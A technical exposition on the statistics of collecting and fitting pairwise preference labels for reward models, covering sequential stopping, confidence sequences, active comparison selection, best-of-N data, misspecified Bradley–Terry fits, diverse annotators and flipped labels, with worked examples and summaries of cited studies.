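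To find the chance $e_k$ that B wins, consider the quantity $e^{-\Delta D}$. One more label multiplies it by $(1-p)/p$ with probability $p$ and by $p/(1-p)$ with probability $1-p$, so on average it does not change. It starts at 1 and must therefore average 1 at the stopping point, where $D$ is $k$ or $-k$:

$$(1-e_k)\,e^{-k\Delta} + e_k\,e^{k\Delta} = 1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e_k = \frac{1}{1+e^{k\Delta}} = \sigma(-k\Delta).$$

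If we label a pair repeatedly until one item leads by $k$ votes, the final verdict also follows the Bradley–Terry model, with a score gap $k$ times as large. For example, if each label favors the better item with probability $p = 0.6$, the odds are 1.5, and stopping at a lead of 8 picks the wrong item with probability $1/(1+1.5^8) = 3.8\%$.

The average number of labels follows from the drift. Each label moves the lead by $2p-1$ on average, so the average lead at the stop is $2p-1$ times the average number of labels, $E[N]$:

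$$E[N] = \frac{k(1-2e_k)}{2p-1} = \frac{8\times 0.925}{0.2} = 37.$$

A fixed majority vote needs about 65 labels for an error of 5%, and about 77 to match the sequential rule's 3.8%. The sequential rule saves labels by stopping early when the votes are one-sided, but about 12% of the time it needs more than 65.

| Win probability p | Error with a lead of 8 | Average labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (no better response) | 64 |
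| 0.52 | 35% | 62 |
| 0.55 | 17% | 53 |
| 0.6 | 3.8% | 37 |
| 0.75 | 0.02% | 16 |

The rule does not guarantee an error rate of 5% or less on pairs closer than about $p = 0.59$, but mistakes on such pairs do little harm. The expected loss, $\Delta\,\sigma(-8\Delta)$, is at most 0.035 units of score, compared with a maximum of about 0.043 for a fixed vote of 64 labels.

This is a case of Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test from the 1940s, which compares two hypotheses, here that A leads by Δ and that B does. Each vote for A multiplies the ratio of their likelihoods by $e^{\Delta}$ and each vote for B divides it by the same factor, so the logarithm of the ratio is $\Delta D$. The test stops when this logarithm reaches $\pm\ln((1-\delta)/\delta)$. For δ = 0.05 and $p = 0.6$, the required lead is 7.3 votes, which rounds up to 8 because votes are whole numbers. *Near-Optimal Non-Parametric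 Sequential Tests and Confidence Sequences with Possibly Dependent Observations* (2022) notes that Wald's formula for the error ignores this overshoot. The true error here is 3.8% instead of 5%.

Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no test with errors as small uses fewer labels on average than the sequential probability ratio test when one of the two hypotheses is true. For small δ, that average is about $\ln(1/\delta)/(\Delta\tanh(\Delta/2))$. This matches the Bretagnolle–Huber lower bound for a single pair, which a vote with a fixed number of labels cannot reach. At δ = 10⁻⁶ and $p = 0.6$, the test can stop when one item leads by 35 votes. This takes about 175 labels on average, against about 555 for a fixed vote.

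A developer who treats labels collected this way as an ordinary sample will overestimate the gap. At $p = 0.6$, about 30% of runs stop within 20 labels. A run that stops at exactly 20 has split 14 votes to 6, which gives an estimated gap of 0.85, while the true gap is 0.41.

### Checking an interval after every label

Wald's test needs a value for Δ in advance. A team without one might compute an ordinary 95% interval after every label and stop when it excludes a tie. The interval then loses its 95% guarantee because, as *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) explains, it is valid only at a sample size chosen in advance. When the responses are equally good, each check has a 5% chance of a false positive, and the team stops at the first one. Peter Armitage and colleagues calculated in 1969 that testing normally distributed data at the 5% level after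 every observation produces a false positive about 37% of the time within 100 observations and 53% within 1,000. If the checks never end, a false positive is certain, because the lead between two equally good responses eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of $\sqrt m$, and an ordinary interval excludes a tie whenever the lead exceeds one such multiple.

One repair is to divide the failure probability δ among the checks, for example by giving check $m$ a share $\delta/(m(m+1))$, so that the shares add up to δ. *Design-Based Confidence Sequences* (2022) advises against such corrections because each share shrinks towards zero, which makes real differences hard to detect. If one item wins 70 of 100 votes, Hoeffding's bound with this correction gives a margin of 0.25 instead of 0.14, so the interval for $p$ still includes 0.5.

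Ville's inequality, which also underlies the self-normalised bounds for linear reward models, gives a much narrower interval. For a candidate value $p_0$, divide the average likelihood of the votes over all win probabilities between 0 and 1 by their likelihood under $p_0$. If A has $k$ of $m$ votes, the integral works out to

$$M_m(p_0) = \frac{\int_0^1 q^k(1-q)^{m-k}\,dq}{p_0^k(1-p_0)^{m-k}} = \frac{1}{(m+1)\,P(k \text{ votes out of } m \mid p_0)}.$$

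If $p_0$ is the true win probability, this ratio starts at 1 and its expected value stays there, so the probability that it ever reaches $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. The interval therefore consists of every $p_0$ under which the observed count has a probability greater than $\delta/(m+1)$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the intervals at all sample sizes contain the true win probability, so the team may stop whenever it likes. Statisticians call such a sequence of intervals a confidence sequence. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) constructs them for many other kinds of data, with widths that shrink as $1/\sqrt m$ apart from logarithmic factors.

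For 70 votes out of 100, this interval runs from 0.54 to 0.83, while the Chernoff interval for a fixed sample runs from 0.57 to 0.81. The disadvantage is greater when the team keeps labeling until there is a clear winner. At $p = 0.6$, the interval takes roughly 250 labels on average to exclude 0.5, because it must allow for every possible gap, however small.

If the budget runs out before the ratio $M_m(p_0)$ reaches $1/\delta$, the team can still reject $p_0$ using a randomised rule. *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) gives this rule, in which the team draws a random number $U$ between 0 and 1 and rejects $p_0$ if $M_m(p_0) \ge U/\delta$. With $\delta = 0.05$ and a ratio of 10, the team would reject $p_0$ half the time, and the total error stays below 5%. The team may draw $U$ only once, at the end.

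### Labelling the pair that the data cover worst

With many prompts and a linear reward model, the error in the estimated score gap of a pair with feature difference $z$ is at most the multiplier $\|z\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$ times the typical error on the labelled pairs. One way to lower the largest of these bounds is to label the pair with the largest multiplier, update $\Sigma$ and repeat.

Consider 1,000 prompts with one pair each and two features. For 999 of the pairs the feature difference is $(1, 0)$, and for the last one it is $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. Start with the identity matrix, $V = I$, and add $zz^\top$ for every label. All pairs begin with the same squared uncertainty, $z^\top V^{-1}z = 1$. After one label on a common pair,

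$$V = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

and the squared uncertainty is 0.5 for the common pairs and $0.25/2 + 0.75 = 0.875$ for the rare one. The rule therefore labels the rare pair next, which makes the two values equal at 0.47. From then on it alternates, so the rare pair receives half of all labels.

The table compares this with random choice. The middle columns give the squared multiplier, which is proportional to the variance of the estimated gap when all labels are equally informative. Each value is one divided by the share of labels in that direction.

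| Share of labels on the rare pair | Common pair | Rare pair | Average over the 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (random) | 1.001 | 1,000 | 2.0 |
| 3% | 1.03 | 33 | 1.06 |
| 50% (worst-case rule) | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |

Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that the smallest achievable value of the largest squared multiplier is $d$, the number of features, and the worst-case rule achieves it here. In the last column, though, random choice has the same average error as that rule. Active choice helps most when a rare kind of prompt matters much more than its frequency suggests, as dangerous requests might.

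*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) uses the same two directions to prove that choosing comparisons at random can fail. The true weights are $\alpha(\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$, so the better response leads by $\alpha/2$ on every prompt. With $\alpha = 2\ln 999 = 13.8$ and 50 random labels, there is a 90% chance that all 50 fall on common pairs and favour the better response. Maximum likelihood, limited to weights of length $\alpha$, then puts all the weight on the first feature and ranks the rare pair the wrong way round. The policy loses 6.9 units of score on that prompt, but the average loss over all prompts is only 0.007, and the proof relies on pairs where the better response is favoured by 999 to 1.

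Their own algorithm chooses the prompt and the two responses with the greatest uncertainty. The guarantee works because every other pair is then at most as uncertain as the labelled one. Each label also reduces uncertainty in its own direction, so the squared uncertainties of the $T$ labelled pairs add up to at most order $d\ln T$, and their average is at most order $d\ln T/T$. The loss on the worst prompt is then of order $1/\sqrt T$, with a factor of $1/\sqrt\gamma$ for the score range.

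### Designs fixed in advance and designs that adapt

The rule above uses only feature differences, so a team can run it before collecting any labels and send the whole list of comparisons to annotators at once. The simpler error bounds for fixed designs therefore still apply. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2024) treats choosing a labelled dataset as a problem of this kind and notes that it had received little attention.

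The information per label, $p(1-p)$, depends on the unknown scores, so a fixed list cannot account for it. Suppose two independent directions each have one pair, with win probabilities of 0.5 and 0.95. A label on the 0.95 pair carries about a fifth as much information, so equalising the two variances requires giving that pair 84% of the labels. With $n$ labels in total, this lowers the larger variance from $42/n$ under an even split to $25/n$. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) cites classical work showing that the best Bradley–Terry design can depend strongly on the true scores. A practical compromise is to label a small pilot sample, estimate the scores and use them to choose the remaining comparisons.

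Das and colleagues update their choice of comparison after every label, weighting each past comparison by its estimated information. Because each choice depends on earlier labels, the bounds need the self-normalised inequalities. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives an adaptive method that, to leading order, needs a number of labels within a constant factor of the lower bound for the particular problem, although the constant depends on the largest score gap.

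Weighting by information assigns many labels to lopsided pairs. A team that only needs to know which response is better can avoid this waste by dropping a pair once a time-uniform interval for its gap excludes zero.

### Several labels per pair or more pairs

A budget of $n$ labels can buy one label on each of $n$ pairs or $k$ labels on each of $n/k$ pairs. For a linear reward model, both choices supply the same total information on average, but fewer distinct pairs cover the feature directions less evenly. The calculation is simple if the gaps are small, the feature differences are normally distributed and all annotators share the same win probabilities. Allow also for a part of each true gap that the features cannot express, with variance $\tau^2$ across pairs. The mean squared error of the linear part of the gap on a new pair is then about

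$$\frac{d\,(4 + k\tau^2)}{n - k(d+1)}.$$

The 4 in the formula comes from label noise and is the reciprocal of the information in one label on a close pair. Labeling the same pair repeatedly averages out this noise, but only labeling new pairs averages out the error from what the features miss. The table gives the square root of the formula for 100 features and 10,000 labels.

| Labels per pair | Pairs | Error if τ = 0 | Error if τ = 1 |
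|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| 50 | 200 | 0.28 | 1.04 |

Labeling a new pair is never worse here than labeling an old one again, and it is much better when the features miss much of what annotators care about or when the number of pairs is close to the number of features. With 4,096 features and 10,000 labels, three labels per pair would cover only about 3,333 pairs, too few to test every direction in feature space.

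Repeated labels are better when pairs are expensive. If writing a prompt and generating two responses costs as much as $c$ labels, then with one label per pair, most of the budget goes to pairs. As long as there are many more pairs than features, the best number of labels per pair is about $2\sqrt c/\tau$, or 4 when $c = 4$ and $\tau = 1$. Repeated labels are also better for deciding about one particular pair, and for test sets, where they are needed to estimate the accuracy ceiling.

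Teams that collect several labels per pair should keep all the votes. Recording only the majority of five votes on a close pair keeps about 70% of the information in them. It also nearly doubles the fitted gap, because a majority favors the stronger item more often than a single vote does.

### Tests on language models

Das and colleagues report the largest savings in labels. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, using a sentiment classifier in place of annotators. A reward model trained on the 5% of a 5,000-pair pool that their method chose was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. In a second experiment, they trained Gemma-2B on dialogues from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. With 2,000 labels each, the policy learned from pairs their method chose beat the one learned from random pairs 60 to 40. The researchers had filled more than half of the second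 pool with pairs whose two responses their simulated annotator scored as nearly equal, which they expected to hurt random choice.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, Ji, He and Gu (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with DPO. Their method collects a label only when the model's implicit score gap is below a threshold, and otherwise trains on the model's own prediction. The printed formula swaps these two cases, but the text and the label counts make the intention clear. The reported results are averages over six benchmarks.

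| Method | Labels | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0 | 57.29 |
| DPO, all labels | 62,000 | 58.66 |
| DPO, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.60 |
| Active labels only | 38,000–43,000 | 58.44–58.50 |
| Active labels plus predicted labels | 32,000 | 59.01 |

Ji and colleagues conclude that their active method matches DPO with about half the labels. Ordinary DPO also did almost as well with 35,700 labels as with 62,000, so most of the reduction in labels did not require selecting comparisons. Without predicted labels, the active method did slightly worse than DPO stopped early. Its advantage over full DPO came mainly from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where it scored 45.5 against 41.9. On the other five benchmarks, its average was 0.3 points lower than full DPO's.

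Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, choose prompts for which the value of the best response is most uncertain. They estimate this uncertainty by running the model several times with randomly disabled connections. A 2025 version of the paper compares the method with uniform sampling on GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3-8B, with GPT-4o-mini supplying the labels and GPT-4o judging most of the results. They report gains of over 13% with limited labels, mostly late in training, but describe the results as somewhat noisy, with high standard errors, because they could do few repeated runs.

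In a more recent test, actively choosing comparisons gave no consistent gain in win rate over choosing them at random, and each update took about 20 times as long. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports this result for online DPO, in which the current policy generates the responses to be labelled, on four models of up to 7 billion parameters. The active method picked the prompts with the most varied responses, and then the pairs with the largest implicit score gaps.

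Active selection prevented some failures. When Gemma-2B trained on harmlessness data with one of the automated judges, random selection lowered its accuracy on general benchmarks by 9.6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 15.9, because some runs collapsed. With active selection, accuracy changed by 0.1 points. The effect was much smaller for the two other models tested on that data.

Oh and colleagues label pairs with large predicted gaps, and Ji and colleagues label pairs with small ones. Neither method measures how well earlier labels cover a pair's features, so the negative result is only weak evidence about the coverage rule. It does fit the two-feature example, in which random choice was as good on average and failed only on a rare direction. Responses sampled from the current policy are also already the ones whose scores matter most for the next update.

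### Best-of-N preference data

Many developers build pairs from $N$ sampled responses, marking the best as chosen and one of the others as rejected. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, show that $N$ changes both the scores a reward model learns and how quickly it learns them.

They assume a judge who always identifies the best response. Their simplest case draws the rejected response independently from the same source, called the base distribution. Let $P_N(y)$ be the chance that $y$ is the best of $N$ samples and $P(y)$ its chance in a single draw. The dataset contains $y$ chosen over $y'$ with probability $P_N(y)P(y')$ and the reverse with probability $P_N(y')P(y)$. The odds are the ratio of $P_N(y)/P(y)$ to $P_N(y')/P(y')$, which is exactly the Bradley–Terry form with the score

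$$r(y) = \ln\frac{P_N(y)}{P(y)} \approx (N-1)\ln F(y) + \text{constant}.$$

Here $F(y)$ is the share of sampled responses that are no better than $y$, and the approximation holds when each response is rare. The ranking is right, but the gaps depend only on percentiles and $N$, not on how strongly people prefer one response to another. The gap between a response at the 90th percentile and one at the median is 0.6 for $N = 2$, 1.8 for $N = 4$ and 8.8 for $N = 16$. A developer should not read these gaps as win probabilities among annotators, or reuse a KL penalty tuned for another $N$.

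In practice, the rejected response comes from the same $N$ samples as the chosen one, so the chosen response always beats it. As with unanimous labels, the best-fitting gaps are then infinite. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, for a model with bounded scores, the fitted gaps approach those of the independent case as $N$ grows.

A larger $N$ widens the margins, but it also concentrates the comparisons on the best responses and so reduces connectivity. In theory, a large $N$ is therefore better when labels are scarce and a small one when they are plentiful. In simulations, $N = 2$ did at least as well as larger values with 8,192 or more pairs, and was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than $N = 8$ at 131,072 pairs. On real prompts with responses from Llama-3.1-8B, 2,048 pairs with $N = 16$ gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with $N = 2$. With more pairs, small $N$ became as accurate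 as large $N$ on these prompts, but never more accurate.

Whether this saves labour depends on how annotators find the best response. Pukdee and colleagues estimate that finding it takes about $\log_2 N$ pairwise comparisons, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament, which requires $N-1$ comparisons. At that rate, 2,048 pairs with $N = 16$ would take 30,720 judgements, nearly four times the 8,192 needed with $N = 2$. The larger $N$ saves labour only if annotators can pick the best of 16 in much less time than 15 separate comparisons would take, as they might with images.

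Developers can also change the base distribution. The learned gap between two responses grows with the share of samples that fall between them in quality. With $N = 4$, Pukdee and colleagues retrained the reward model after adding or removing responses in different score ranges. For safety data, adding low-scoring responses raised accuracy and adding high-scoring ones lowered it substantially, as expected if the important distinction is between harmful and mediocre answers. For school mathematics, adding high-scoring responses also lowered accuracy, while removing middling ones raised it. The researchers attribute the gain from removing middling responses to the sampled answers already being strong.

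## When the labels do not follow the model

Most of the guarantees so far assumed that some set of scores reproduces the true win probabilities. Annotators can break this assumption in several ways. As a group, they may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. They may want different things, so that one score per response has to represent many people's preferences. A few annotators may supply thousands of labels that reflect their habits, and some labels may be mistakes. These problems change what the fitted scores mean, and some also invalidate the bounds.

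### The target of a misspecified fit

Minimising the logistic loss on a pair is the same as minimising the KL divergence between its true and predicted win probabilities. Averaging over pairs gives Theorem 5.2 of Pukdee and colleagues, from the paper that defined connectivity. With unlimited labels, the fit minimises

$$\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_{ij}\,\|\,\sigma(r_i-r_j)\bigr),$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the true probability that item $i$ beats item $j$ and $w_{ij}$ is the share of labels on that pair. DPO with a restricted policy class has a target of the same form, but here the weights matter even when every response has its own free score.

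Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.6. With equal numbers of labels on the three pairs, the fitted scores are all equal. If 80% of the labels compare A with B and the other two pairs get 10% each, the fitted scores are 0.17 for A, 0 for C and −0.17 for B. If the 80% compare B with C instead, B comes first and C last. The preferences are the same in all three cases, so the ranking changes only because the pairs are sampled differently.

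Pukdee and colleagues tested the result by altering the win probabilities in their synthetic data so that no scores could reproduce them, while keeping the target scores the same. As the number of labels rose from 128 to 131,072, the error in the scores fell from 0.25 to 0.07, about as it did with labels that followed the model. The average error in the win probabilities fell only from 0.102 to 0.066, compared with 0.028 for labels that followed the model. More labels could not remove all of this error because even the target scores did not match the altered probabilities.

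### Which bounds survive

The bound for linear reward models, Lemma 3.1 of Zhu and colleagues, still holds for a fixed list of pairs if we replace the true weights with the weights $\theta^\circ$ that minimise the expected loss on those pairs. Its proof used two facts. The loss is curved, which does not depend on the labels, and the gradient at the true weights is pure noise. The gradient at $\theta^\circ$ contains the terms

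$$y_i - \sigma(\theta^\circ\!\cdot z_i) = (y_i - p_i) + \bigl(p_i - \sigma(\theta^\circ\!\cdot z_i)\bigr).$$

The first part is label noise, as before. The second part is the misfit on pair $i$. The misfits, each multiplied by its $z_i$, sum to exactly zero over all pairs, because otherwise a small change in $\theta^\circ$ would lower the expected loss. The rest of the proof is unchanged. If the developer draws the pairs at random, this sum is zero only on average, and its variation adds noise that the usual standard errors leave out.

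Bounds that compare the likelihood of each candidate with that of the truth do not carry over so easily. The confidence sets of Lee, Yun and Jun rely on the expected value of a likelihood ratio staying constant. In the cycle with equal numbers of labels, the best-fitting scores for A, B and C are all zero. Each new label multiplies the likelihood ratio of the scores 2, 0 and −2 to these best-fitting scores by 1.037 on average, so the ratio's expected value grows without limit and Ville's inequality no longer controls the ratio. The Hellinger bound for neural reward models has the same problem, because its proof assumes that the truth is one of the candidates.

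### Measuring misfit with triangles

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure how far preferences are from the Bradley–Terry model by going around triangles of responses. For three responses to the same prompt, the curl is the sum of the log-odds around the triangle:

$$c(A,B,C) = \ln\frac{p_{AB}}{p_{BA}} + \ln\frac{p_{BC}}{p_{CB}} + \ln\frac{p_{CA}}{p_{AC}}.$$

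Here $p_{AB}$ is the probability that A beats B. Under the model, each log-odds is a difference of two scores, so the three differences cancel and the curl is zero. Conversely, if the curl is zero for every triangle, the model holds, and we can take each response's score to be its log-odds against a fixed response C. The triangle-curl, $I$, is the average of $c^2$ over three responses drawn independently for the same prompt. Apart from technical conditions, it is zero exactly when the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.

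A preference cycle always has a nonzero curl, but preferences with a consistent order can have one too. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with probability 0.75. The order is A, B, C, but under the model the first two probabilities imply that A beats C with probability 0.9, and the curl is $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$. With equal numbers of labels for each pair, the fit predicts 68% for the two adjacent pairs and 82% for A against C. The ranking is correct, but each fitted probability is off by about 7 points.

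The triangle-curl limits how well any reward model can do. Define the excess loss as the average logistic loss minus that of an ideal predictor that knows every pair's win probability. Give each response its average log-odds against a random response as a score. Wills and colleagues show that the gaps between these scores are the best approximation to the true log-odds in mean squared error, and that the remaining error is exactly $I/3$. The second derivative of the logistic loss is at most ¼, so an error of $e$ in the log-odds costs at most $e^2/8$. A sufficiently flexible reward model can therefore reach an excess loss of at most

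$$\frac18\cdot\frac{I}{3} = \frac{I}{24}.$$

The same argument gives a lower bound if every true and every predicted win probability lies between $a$ and $1-a$. The second derivative is then at least $a^2$, so every model in the class has excess loss at least $a^2I/6$.

In the cycle with probabilities of 0.6, suppose the responses are drawn at random from A, B and C, so that a third of the pairs compare a response with itself. The fitted scores are all equal, and the excess loss is $\tfrac23\,\mathrm{KL}(0.6\,\|\,0.5) = 0.0134$. The curl of the triangle is $3\ln 1.5 = 1.22$ and three random responses are all different with probability 2/9, which gives $I = 0.329$. The upper bound is 0.0137, close to the exact value. The lower bound is 0.0088 for reward models whose predictions stay between 0.4 and 0.6. If the scores can range from −1 to 1, the lower bound falls to 0.0008.

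Wills and colleagues use Pinsker's inequality to show that a model with excess loss $L$ is at most $\sqrt{2L}$ less accurate than the best possible predictor. For the cycle, this bound is 16 percentage points. The actual loss of accuracy is 6.7 points, because the tied scores are right half the time and the best predictor, which need not use scores, is right 56.7% of the time.

### When misfit matters more than sampling error

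Their finite-sample theorem adds the misfit to the other two sources of error. For a neural network whose scores are clipped to lie between $-B$ and $B$, the excess loss is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

$$\text{approximation error} + \frac{I}{24} + 8\,\mathfrak R_n + 2\ln(1+e^{2B})\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

$\mathfrak R_n$ is the Rademacher complexity of the network's scores. The approximation error shrinks as the network grows, but slowly when the input has many dimensions. For example, if the average log-odds are a Lipschitz function of a 100-dimensional input, halving the approximation term requires a network whose depth times width is about 34 million times larger. The theorem also excludes certain preferences (those with probability 0 or 1), because their log-odds would be infinite.

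With $B = 1$, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 labels, the last term alone is 0.058, about four times the 0.0137 from the cycle. The two become equal at about 180,000 labels, and the bound also includes the complexity term. For a typical dataset, sampling error therefore makes up most of the bound, even if the preferences contain a clear cycle.

### Annotators who want different things

Suppose that 40% of annotators prefer A by a score gap of 5 and 60% prefer B by a gap of 2. Each annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The average gap is $0.4\times5 - 0.6\times2 = +0.8$, so A is better on average. A random label favours A with probability

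$$0.4\,\sigma(5) + 0.6\,\sigma(-2) = 0.469,$$

and the fitted gap is −0.12, so B comes out ahead. The logistic curve is nearly flat at a gap of 5, so the strong preference of the 40% counts for little more than a mild one. The Chernoff bound holds here without modification, and with more labels it gives an ever tighter interval around −0.12.

Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang study the resulting loss under the name distortion, which compares the average utility that people get from a trained policy with the best achievable average. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) cites Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang's result that the option with the highest average utility can't be identified, even with unlimited annotators, if each gives only one label. In the example, labels favour A with probability 0.469, and they would do the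 same if every annotator preferred B by 0.12. One label per person has the same distribution in both populations, so no method can tell them apart, although the average gap is +0.8 in the example and −0.12 in the other population.

Two labels from each person can distinguish the divided population from the uniform one. If the same person compares A and B twice, independently, the two answers agree 87% of the time in the divided population and 50% of the time in the uniform one.

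### How many repeats per person

Aiyer and Shao ask how many times each person must compare the same pair to reveal the order of the average gaps. They assume all gaps lie within a known limit. An obvious method estimates each person's gap from $d$ repeats, clips the estimate to the limit and averages over people. Clipping introduces a bias of order $1/\sqrt d$, because if someone's true gap equals the limit, it removes every overestimate and keeps the underestimates. Ordering two responses whose average gaps differ by $\Delta$ can then take on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ repeats per person, however many people take part.

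A different estimate for each person removes most of this bias. If A wins $W$ of the $d$ repeats, use

$$H_W - H_{d-W}, \qquad H_k = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1k, \quad H_0 = 0.$$

The expected value of this estimate is the sum of the first $d$ terms of an infinite series that adds up to the true gap:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{p^k-(1-p)^k}{k} \;\longrightarrow\; \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The missing terms shrink exponentially in $d$. For a gap of 1, the bias is 0.07 with five repeats and 0.009 with ten. The method therefore needs on the order of $\ln(1/\Delta)$ repeats, and Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can use a smaller order. They also give a version that randomises the number of repeats and uses a constant number per person on average.

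The constant depends on the largest gap, because the terms $p^k$ shrink slowly when $p$ is close to 1. In the population with gaps of 5 and −2, the expected estimate is −0.06 with one repeat, +0.02 with ten and +0.20 with twenty, while the true average is +0.8. Real platforms rarely collect that many repeats. Aiyer and Shao note that Arena's January 2024 dataset contained 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. The repeats must also be independent, but someone who remembers their first answer will probably give it again.

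The average gap is also a debatable target. The unit of the score scale is a convention, so a gap of 5 may mean that an annotator cares a great deal or only that they choose very consistently. A developer who does not want to compare strength of feeling between people could defend choosing B, which 60% of annotators prefer.

The average and the majority agree if people's gaps on a pair are spread symmetrically around their average. Each person above the average can then be paired with one equally far below it. If the average is positive, the two win probabilities add up to more than one, so most labels favour the response with the higher average score. The logistic fit can still rank the responses in other pairs wrongly. Suppose everyone gives accuracy a weight of 1, while half of the annotators give style a weight of 4 and half a weight of −2. Labels on pairs that differ only in style favour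 the better-styled response 55% of the time, which gives a fitted weight of 0.2 instead of the average, 1. If A is one unit more accurate than B but two units worse in style, the average gap is −1, but the fitted gap is +0.6.

The sign estimator, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, addresses this by choosing the weights that disagree with the fewest labels, so it uses only which option the majority prefers in each pair. It can need many labels. In the example, 49.7% of labels on the mixed pair favour A, and Hoeffding's bound requires about 180,000 labels on such a pair to identify the majority with 95% confidence.

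### Many labels from few annotators

Labels from the same annotator share that person's habits, such as a liking for long answers, so they lack the independence that the Chernoff bound requires. If each annotator gives $k$ labels and any two labels from the same annotator have correlation ρ, the variance of the average label is larger than for independent labels by the factor

$$1 + (k-1)\rho.$$

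Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect. Dividing the number of labels by it gives the effective sample size, which the table shows for 10,000 labels and ρ = 0.05.

| Annotators | Labels each | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 200 | 10.95 | 913 |
| 200 | 50 | 3.45 | 2,900 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.45 | 6,900 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 10,000 |

With 50 annotators, the usual standard errors are too small by a factor of 3.3. Collecting more labels from the same 50 people hardly helps, because the effective sample size can't exceed $50/0.05 = 1{,}000$. If a developer uses one language model as the only judge, its labels have the same correlation, and the aim is to learn what a population of judges would say, the effective sample size can't exceed 20.

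We can still get a valid bound by treating each annotator's average as one observation. With 50 independent annotators, Hoeffding's bound gives a margin of 0.19 at δ = 0.05, because it allows for each annotator always giving the same answer. Bernstein's bound uses the variance of the annotators' averages, which is 0.0137 if labels are evenly split, and gives a margin of 0.07. Applying Hoeffding's bound to all 10,000 labels as if they were independent would give a margin of 0.014.

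The design effect matters for a fitted weight only if an annotator's habit always pushes the weight in the same direction. A habit of picking the response on the left adds little error to the weight on length if the longer response appears on the left half of the time, but a preference for long answers pushes that weight up with every label.

### Flipped labels

Some labels are mistakes, such as a misclick or a misread instruction. Suppose each label is reversed with probability ε, regardless of the pair. The observed win probability is then

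$$\tilde p = \tfrac12 + (1-2\varepsilon)\left(p-\tfrac12\right),$$

so the part of the signal that distinguishes the responses shrinks by a factor of $1-2\varepsilon$. The assumption of Christiano and colleagues that people answer at random 10% of the time corresponds to a flip rate of 5%.

Flips preserve the order of every pair, but the flipped labels no longer follow the Bradley–Terry model. With ε = 0.1, a true gap of 2 looks like 1.42, and a gap of 4 looks like 2.05 instead of the 2.83 needed for the gaps to add up. Three responses spaced 2 apart therefore have a curl of 0.78, even though the true preferences follow the model exactly.

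Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct the loss for a known flip rate. If $\ell^+$ is the usual loss on a recorded label and $\ell^-$ is the loss if the label were reversed, they minimise

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell^+ - \varepsilon\,\ell^-}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

The average of this loss over the random flips equals the loss on the unflipped label. For policies whose log-probabilities are linear in known features, they prove the same kind of error bound as Lemma 3.1 with an extra factor of $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$. The number of labels needed therefore grows by a factor of $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, which is 1.6 at a flip rate of 10% and 25 at 40%. This increase is unavoidable for nearly equal responses, because random flips reduce the information in a label by the same factor. The reduction is greater for lopsided pairs. At a gap of 3 and a flip rate of 10%, a noisy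 label carries 4.1 times less information than a clean one.

The corrected loss simplifies to the ordinary loss minus a straight line:

$$\log\left(1+e^{-\Delta}\right) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,\Delta,$$

where Δ is the implicit score gap in favour of the recorded winner. As the gap grows, the ordinary loss pulls it wider with less and less force, but the extra term pulls with a constant force, 0.125 at ε = 0.1 and 2 at ε = 0.4. If each pair has one label and the policy is flexible enough to fit each one separately, the corrected loss has no minimum and falls without limit. The theorem avoids this by limiting the size of the weights.

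The short training runs also limit the problem. Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, used a sentiment classifier as the true reward, and reversed 40% of 10,000 training labels. They trained the policies for 1,000 steps of 16 pairs each, or 1.6 passes over the data.

| Method | Average reward after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| DPO on clean labels | 0.99 |
| DPO on flipped labels | 0.88 |
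| Conservative DPO | 0.83 |
| IPO | 0.82 |
| Corrected loss | 0.99 |

Conservative DPO adds a small share of the reversed label's loss instead of subtracting it. This keeps the estimated reward gaps from growing too large but pulls them further towards zero, so it does not correct for the flipped labels.

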